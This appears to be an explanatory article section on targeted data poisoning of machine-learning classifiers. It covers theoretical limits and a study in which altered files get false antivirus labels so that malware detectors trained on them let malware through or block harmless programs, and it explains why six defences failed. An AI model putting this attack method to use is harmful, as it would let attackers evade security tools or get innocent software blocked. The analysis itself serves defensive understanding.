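On the census data, changing two or four times as many labels as the upper bound sharply reduced accuracy without making the desired label more likely. Extra poison can therefore increase collateral damage and bring Mallory no closer to her first goal. Gupta and colleagues also suggest that someone in Bob's position who wants to contest a decision could ask which few training labels it may depend on and check whether they are correct.

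### A guarantee when each input may have its own attack

Learning theorists study how well any learning algorithm can do against the best possible attack. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who sees the training set and one test input, and can then replace a share η of the training examples with any examples she likes, including mislabelled ones. The adversarial error is the probability that she can make the classifier misclassify that input.

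The adversarial error differs from the error rate after an attack because Mallory may choose new poison for every input. Suppose the pristine detector classifies all 10,000 test apps correctly, and Mallory can get any one of 1,000 of them blocked, each with its own poison and without affecting the rest. After any single attack, the detector's accuracy is 99.99% and the PDR is 0.9999. The adversarial error is 10%, because one app in ten is open to attack. It indicates how many people an attacker could have chosen to harm, whereas overall accuracy after one attack reflects only those harmed by that attack.

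The best guarantee depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible combination. A more flexible family has a larger d and is easier to force into an error on one target. Hanneke and colleagues show that if some classifier in the family is right about every input, the lowest achievable adversarial error is on the order of dη. With d = 10 and 0.1% of the data poisoned, that is 1%, up to a constant factor.

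In most real problems no classifier is perfect. In that case, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) show in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, the unavoidable extra error is on the order of √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 10% for the same numbers. The learning algorithm must use randomness to achieve this rate.

They explain why with a coin-tossing example. Alice sees a record of 10,000 fair coin tosses and has to predict one more, with a 50% chance of being right. Mallory knows the outcome of that toss and may alter 100 of the recorded tosses, or 1%. If Alice always predicts the more common side, Mallory can usually reverse the majority, because the number of heads is within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time. Overall, Alice would be wrong about 98% of the time. If she instead picks 101 tosses at random and predicts their majority, only about one of them will be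 altered, and her error rises from 50% to roughly 58%. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that randomness can give the same guarantee even if Mallory sees Alice's random choices before altering the data.

The theorem describes how the error grows with the budget, but it can't certify a typical classifier. With d = 10 and 0.1% poison, the explicit formulas give a range for the extra error from 0.3% to far above 100%. The upper limit is informative only when dη is below about four in a million.

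The average success rates that Xu and colleagues criticise are useful for estimating what share of the data a particular attack can successfully target, because each random target in such tests gets its own poison. In Geiping and colleagues' tests, gradient matching forced the desired label about 90% of the time on randomly drawn targets, while the attacked networks kept an accuracy of about 92%.

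## Malware detectors that learn from antivirus labels

In the CIFAR-10 attacks with gradient matching, every poison image kept its true label, so the attacker had to shift the decision boundary indirectly, usually with hundreds of images. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues published an attack on malware detectors in which the poison files get false labels, although the attacker never assigns the labels. They tested it both for letting malware through and for getting harmless software blocked, whereas StingRay's malware experiments covered only the first.

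### How an antivirus verdict becomes a training label

A malware detector may learn from millions of labelled files, far more than analysts can examine by hand, so its developers often take the labels from antivirus products, usually through VirusTotal. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) labelled a public data set of 3.2 million files this way. They counted a file as benign if none of about 70 antivirus products flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first reached VirusTotal. They counted it as malicious if five or more products without known ties to one another flagged it, and they discarded the rest.

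Antivirus products still rely heavily on signatures, which are specific patterns found in known malware. A learned detector usually summarises much more of the file, for example by counting how often each byte value occurs. A very small edit can therefore change an antivirus verdict while barely affecting the detector's summary. Yang and colleagues altered malware to escape one antivirus product at a time and succeeded for 91% of the files, averaged over 13 products. They also found changes that made ten of the 13 products flag harmless files, with an average success rate of 86%.

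This lets Mallory train the detector on the target itself with the wrong label, an option that Suciu and colleagues had dismissed as impractical. Unlike StingRay's poison, a file with a flipped antivirus verdict can be nearly identical to the target and still carry the label Mallory wants. The attack still counts as clean-label poisoning, although the labels are now false.

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) showed in *Trust Under Siege* that an attacker can change labels pooled from several antivirus products in one direction, from harmless to malicious. They made a small addition to 160 harmless Android apps and uploaded them to VirusTotal, where an average of 13 out of 62 products flagged each app. As a control, they uploaded 20,284 harmless apps that they had unpacked and repacked without the addition, and no product flagged any of them. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) had written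 in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that such labels would be "impossible for an attacker to control", so they used only correctly labelled harmless files as poison.

The antivirus industry has known of the problem for longer. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), a conference talk, reported that someone had sent about 300 altered copies of clean files to VirusTotal in spring 2013. Many antivirus companies shared the files with one another and began to flag them, which led to false alarms on clean software. One of the files came from printer software, so this was probably the campaign that made Microsoft's antivirus program quarantine printer code.

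### Who is harmed in each direction

Yang and colleagues call the attack evasion when it gets Mallory's malware past the detector, which harms Alice and her users. They call it defamation when it makes the detector block Bob's harmless program. One harmless target in their tests was the main scanning process of Kaspersky's antivirus software.

There may also be many victims in Alice's position, because poison collected into a public data set can affect every detector trained on it, including ones Mallory has never heard of. She only has to submit files and see the antivirus verdicts, and doesn't need to know the detectors' features, algorithms or training data. By contrast, StingRay's attacker succeeded against only 3% of her targets when she knew 20% of the features of an Android detector. Yang and colleagues' attacker can do without this knowledge because her poison resembles the target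 in almost any features a detector might use.

### Sixty targets and eight detectors

Yang and colleagues collected 241,070 Windows programs, about half of them malicious, and used 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The targets were 30 malicious and 30 benign files from the test set. Detectors trained on unpoisoned data classified all 60 correctly, so every successful attack changed a correct decision. For the main test, the researchers counted a file as benign only if none of 13 antivirus products flagged it.

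They made between 5 and 100 mislabeled near copies of each target. They then retrained eight detectors from scratch, each on the poison for all 60 targets at once. The table shows the share of targets misclassified, averaged over the detectors.

| Poison files per target | Share of training data per target | Share for all 60 targets | Evasion | Defamation | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
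| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 54.17% | 58.33% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 69.58% | 71.25% | 70.42% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 83.73% | 80.42% | 82.08% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 85.41% | 81.25% | 83.33% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 96.66% | 87.50% | 92.08% |

When Microsoft Defender alone supplied the labels, the success rate at the largest budget was 97.92% and was almost the same in both directions. Yang and colleagues suggest that defamation did worse with 13 products because the poison files combined changes aimed at several products, which made them less like the target.

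The 0.06% budget is for one target, but each detector behind the 92.08% result learned from training data that was 3.7% poison in total, and the poison for one target may have helped or hindered the attack on another. The researchers also attacked two targets separately, the WannaCry ransomware and the Kaspersky program. With 100 poison files, all eight detectors misclassified each target. With five files, four detectors misclassified WannaCry and six misclassified the Kaspersky program. Poison made up at most 0.06% of the training data in these tests, but two targets are too few to estimate a success rate.

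The 92.08% also leaves out the first half of the attack, getting the altered copies mislabelled, because the researchers used only targets for which this had already worked. A malicious file's altered copy was mislabelled only if all 13 products missed it. If the attacker's success with each product were independent, this would happen for about 28% of malicious files. Success with one product probably makes success with another more likely, so the true share may be higher, but the study doesn't report it. Defamation was easier under this labelling rule, since a single false alarm was enough.

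Results for individual detectors were also less predictable than the averages. MalConv2 misclassified 58 of the 60 targets with 25 poison files per target, but 42 with 50 files and 52 with 100. Extra poison shouldn't protect the targets, so much of this variation is probably due to chance in training.

### What happened to the other decisions

Without poisoning, the eight detectors had a mean F1 score of 97.43%. Yang and colleagues report six poisoned settings, which combine two sources of labels with three choices of target (WannaCry, the Kaspersky program, or all 60 files). The lowest mean F1 score in these settings was 97.28%, which gives a performance drop ratio (PDR) of about 0.998. On a test set of roughly 48,000 files, this drop means about 70 more wrong decisions.

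This lowest score came from a setting with WannaCry as the only target. The two settings with 60 targets used about sixty times as much poison, yet the mean F1 score fell by only 0.06 and 0.08 percentage points, compared with 0.15 for WannaCry. These differences are more likely due to chance than to the poison. The researchers seem to have trained one clean model of each detector, so a clean model that happened to score slightly high would make all six poisoned settings look worse.

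The next table shows each detector's results in the test with 60 targets and 13 antivirus products. The success rates are for the largest budget, and the poisoned F1 scores are means over all five budgets.

| Detector | What it analyses | Targets misclassified | Clean F1 | Poisoned F1 | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER-style | Summary statistics | 93.33% | 99.17% | 99.14% | 1.000 |
| MalConv | Raw bytes | 88.33% | 98.71% | 98.58% | 0.999 |
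| MalConv2 | Raw bytes | 86.67% | 98.64% | 98.69% | 1.001 |
| PE-Miner | File structure | 90.00% | 98.87% | 98.85% | 1.000 |
| OpcodeTransformer | Program instructions | 100% | 93.48% | 93.96% | 1.005 |
| MalGraph | A graph of the program | 90.00% | 96.39% | 95.97% | 0.996 |
| IMCFN | The file as an image | 100% | 97.00% | 97.07% | 1.001 |
| InceptionV3 | The file as an image | 88.33% | 97.15% | 96.73% | 0.996 |

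Three of the eight ratios exceed 1, as do ten of the 48 in the whole study. Chance in training can produce such values even if the poison has no benefit. OpcodeTransformer has both the highest of the 48 ratios (1.007, with 60 targets) and the lowest (0.994, with one target), so its scores evidently vary a good deal between training runs.

When results are averaged over the detectors, OpcodeTransformer's gain offsets the losses of MalGraph and InceptionV3. Those two each made about 200 more wrong decisions than their clean versions, and only 35 to 40 of these extra errors were on the targets.

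The F1 scores are averaged over budgets, so they include models trained with only five poison files per target and don't describe the same set of models as the success rate of 92.08%. If the damage grew with the budget, the average would understate the damage at the largest budget. The published standard deviations limit this error, since none of five numbers can lie more than two standard deviations from their mean. The mean F1 score at the largest budget was therefore at least about 97.1%, a ratio of 0.996.

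The F1 scores slightly overstate the collateral damage because the test set includes the targets. Each additional error lowers F1 by about 0.002 points. Averaged over budgets and detectors, the 13-product attack caused errors on about 46 of the 60 targets, which would lower F1 by almost 0.1 points, but mean F1 fell by only 0.06. The poisoned detectors therefore made slightly fewer errors than the clean ones on the other files combined. The attack came close to achieving Mallory's second goal, at least as measured by a summary score.

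But a summary score can't show whether the attack also affected files similar to the targets. The next version of Bob's program and his other programs probably resemble the one Mallory attacked, but the study doesn't test whether the detectors block those too. It also doesn't report false alarms separately.

To measure the damage, Lan and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged either 1% or 0.1% of harmless apps, then measured how much malware it caught. They targeted TikTok and repeated the test on ten random splits of about 40,000 apps, simulating the poison instead of uploading it. Five poison examples (0.015% of the training data) made a linear detector block TikTok in all ten runs at the 1% setting, but even 1,000 examples never did at the 0.1% setting. A success rate for defamation is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate that the operator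 accepts.

The evidence on collateral damage also depends on the threshold. At the 1% setting, a neural network detected 90.4% of malware before poisoning and between 89.9% and 91.4% afterwards. At the 0.1% setting, it detected 51.9% before poisoning and between 44.4% and 59.6% afterwards, depending on the number of poison examples, which is 0.86 to 1.15 times the original rate. The standard deviations between runs were mostly above ten percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a serious loss.

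### Six defences against near copies

Yang and colleagues tried six defences at the largest budget. Five are filters that rank training files by how suspicious they look, and the researchers removed the top 5% of each class. The sixth, DPA, splits the training data into five parts, trains a detector on each and combines their votes. The table shows the share of targets that the detectors still misclassified, averaged over all eight detectors.

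| Defence | Labels from Microsoft Defender | Labels from 13 products |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 92.1% |
| Spectral Signature | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| Sphere/Slab Filtering | 92.3% | 85.0% |
| Beatrix | 90.2% | 84.6% |
| Loss-Based Filtering | 90.0% | 82.9% |
| SCAn | 94.0% | 84.8% |
| DPA | 90.4% | 86.6% |

These means are calculated from the study's results for each detector. The means printed in the study differ from them by up to two points but support the same conclusion.

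Each class contained about 3,000 poison files, and each filter removed about 4,400 files per class, enough to have stopped the attack completely. The filters failed because they ranked many ordinary files as more suspicious than the poison. Such filters flag files with unusual features or an unusual effect on training, and a near copy of an ordinary program may have neither.

DPA can guarantee protection only when the poison reaches a minority of the parts. With 100 poison files per target, each of the five parts receives about 20, so all five detectors learn from poison.

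Loss-Based Filtering produced the largest single improvement, reducing the attack's success rate against IMCFN from 100% to 55%. In seven of the 48 combinations of defence and detector with 13-product labels, the attack succeeded more often with the defence than without it. DPA, for example, raised the success rate against MalConv2 from 86.67% to 95%.

Yang and colleagues don't report F1 scores after the defences, so the harm to other decisions is unknown. That harm can be large. Lan and colleagues applied the Deep k-NN filter to a detector that analyses sequences of API calls, which are an app's requests to ready-made functions such as Android's. With the threshold set for 0.1% false alarms, the filter's stricter version stopped the attack on TikTok in every run. But applying the same version to clean training data reduced the share of malware that the detector caught from 58.9% to 12.1%.

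### What the VirusTotal test established

Labels from 13 antivirus products only approximate those from VirusTotal, which uses about 70. Yang and colleagues therefore uploaded 30 harmless and 30 malicious files to VirusTotal, each before and after alteration. Alteration raised the average number of products that flagged a harmless file from 0 to 25.90. Many data sets use a threshold of about ten, and Joyce and colleagues require five, so an attacker can get false "malicious" labels from the real service.

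For the malware, the average number of detections fell from 52.40 to 29.43. The altered files would still count as malicious under either threshold, and Joyce and colleagues' rule treats a file as benign only if it has no detections. The test therefore didn't show that evasion works with VirusTotal's labels. Yang and colleagues estimate that changes aimed at all 70 products would still affect only a tiny part of each file, but they didn't try this. Evasion worked better than defamation in the laboratory, but results from the real service support only defamation. Severi and colleagues' claim that attackers can't control pooled labels has so far held up for attacks that need malware to be labelled benign.

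The results for all eight detectors also depend on the victim collecting Mallory's altered files with their labels and training on them. The test didn't show that anyone would do this, and Yang and colleagues list the assumption among the study's limits. Two past incidents make it plausible. Batchelder and Jia reported that two of the crafted files from 2013 ended up in the test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes many machine-made variants of one ransomware program on a virus-sharing platform. Some of the variants couldn't run but still received that ransomware's label. Neither source shows that a detector learned from such files.

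A careful collector might exclude most of the poison. Joyce and colleagues discard any file that closely resembles one they have already chosen from the same week, then draw files at random up to a weekly limit. If Mallory uploaded 100 near copies in one week, probably no more than one would get in. But the filter doesn't compare files from different weeks, so it would miss copies that arrived months apart. A later scan could also clear a file once antivirus companies had corrected a false alarm, but Joyce and colleagues guarantee a later scan only for files that already seem benign.

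Yang and colleagues recommend limiting the number of similar files, recording where each file came from and checking labels that change abruptly. None of their six defences filtered out near copies, which the attack depends on, so it's unclear how much of the 92.08% success rate would remain against a data set built like *EMBER2024*. Even five poison files per target gave a success rate of 56.25%, but the study didn't test the attack with only one.

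Another possible remedy for defamation is to compare new files with known harmless ones. Boris Sharov of Dr.Web told KrebsOnSecurity that a good antivirus company does this routinely. To catch this attack, the check would have to recognise near copies as well as exact ones. It would protect well-known programs better than Bob's hiking app because, as Sharov admitted, his company can't "gather all the clean files in the world".
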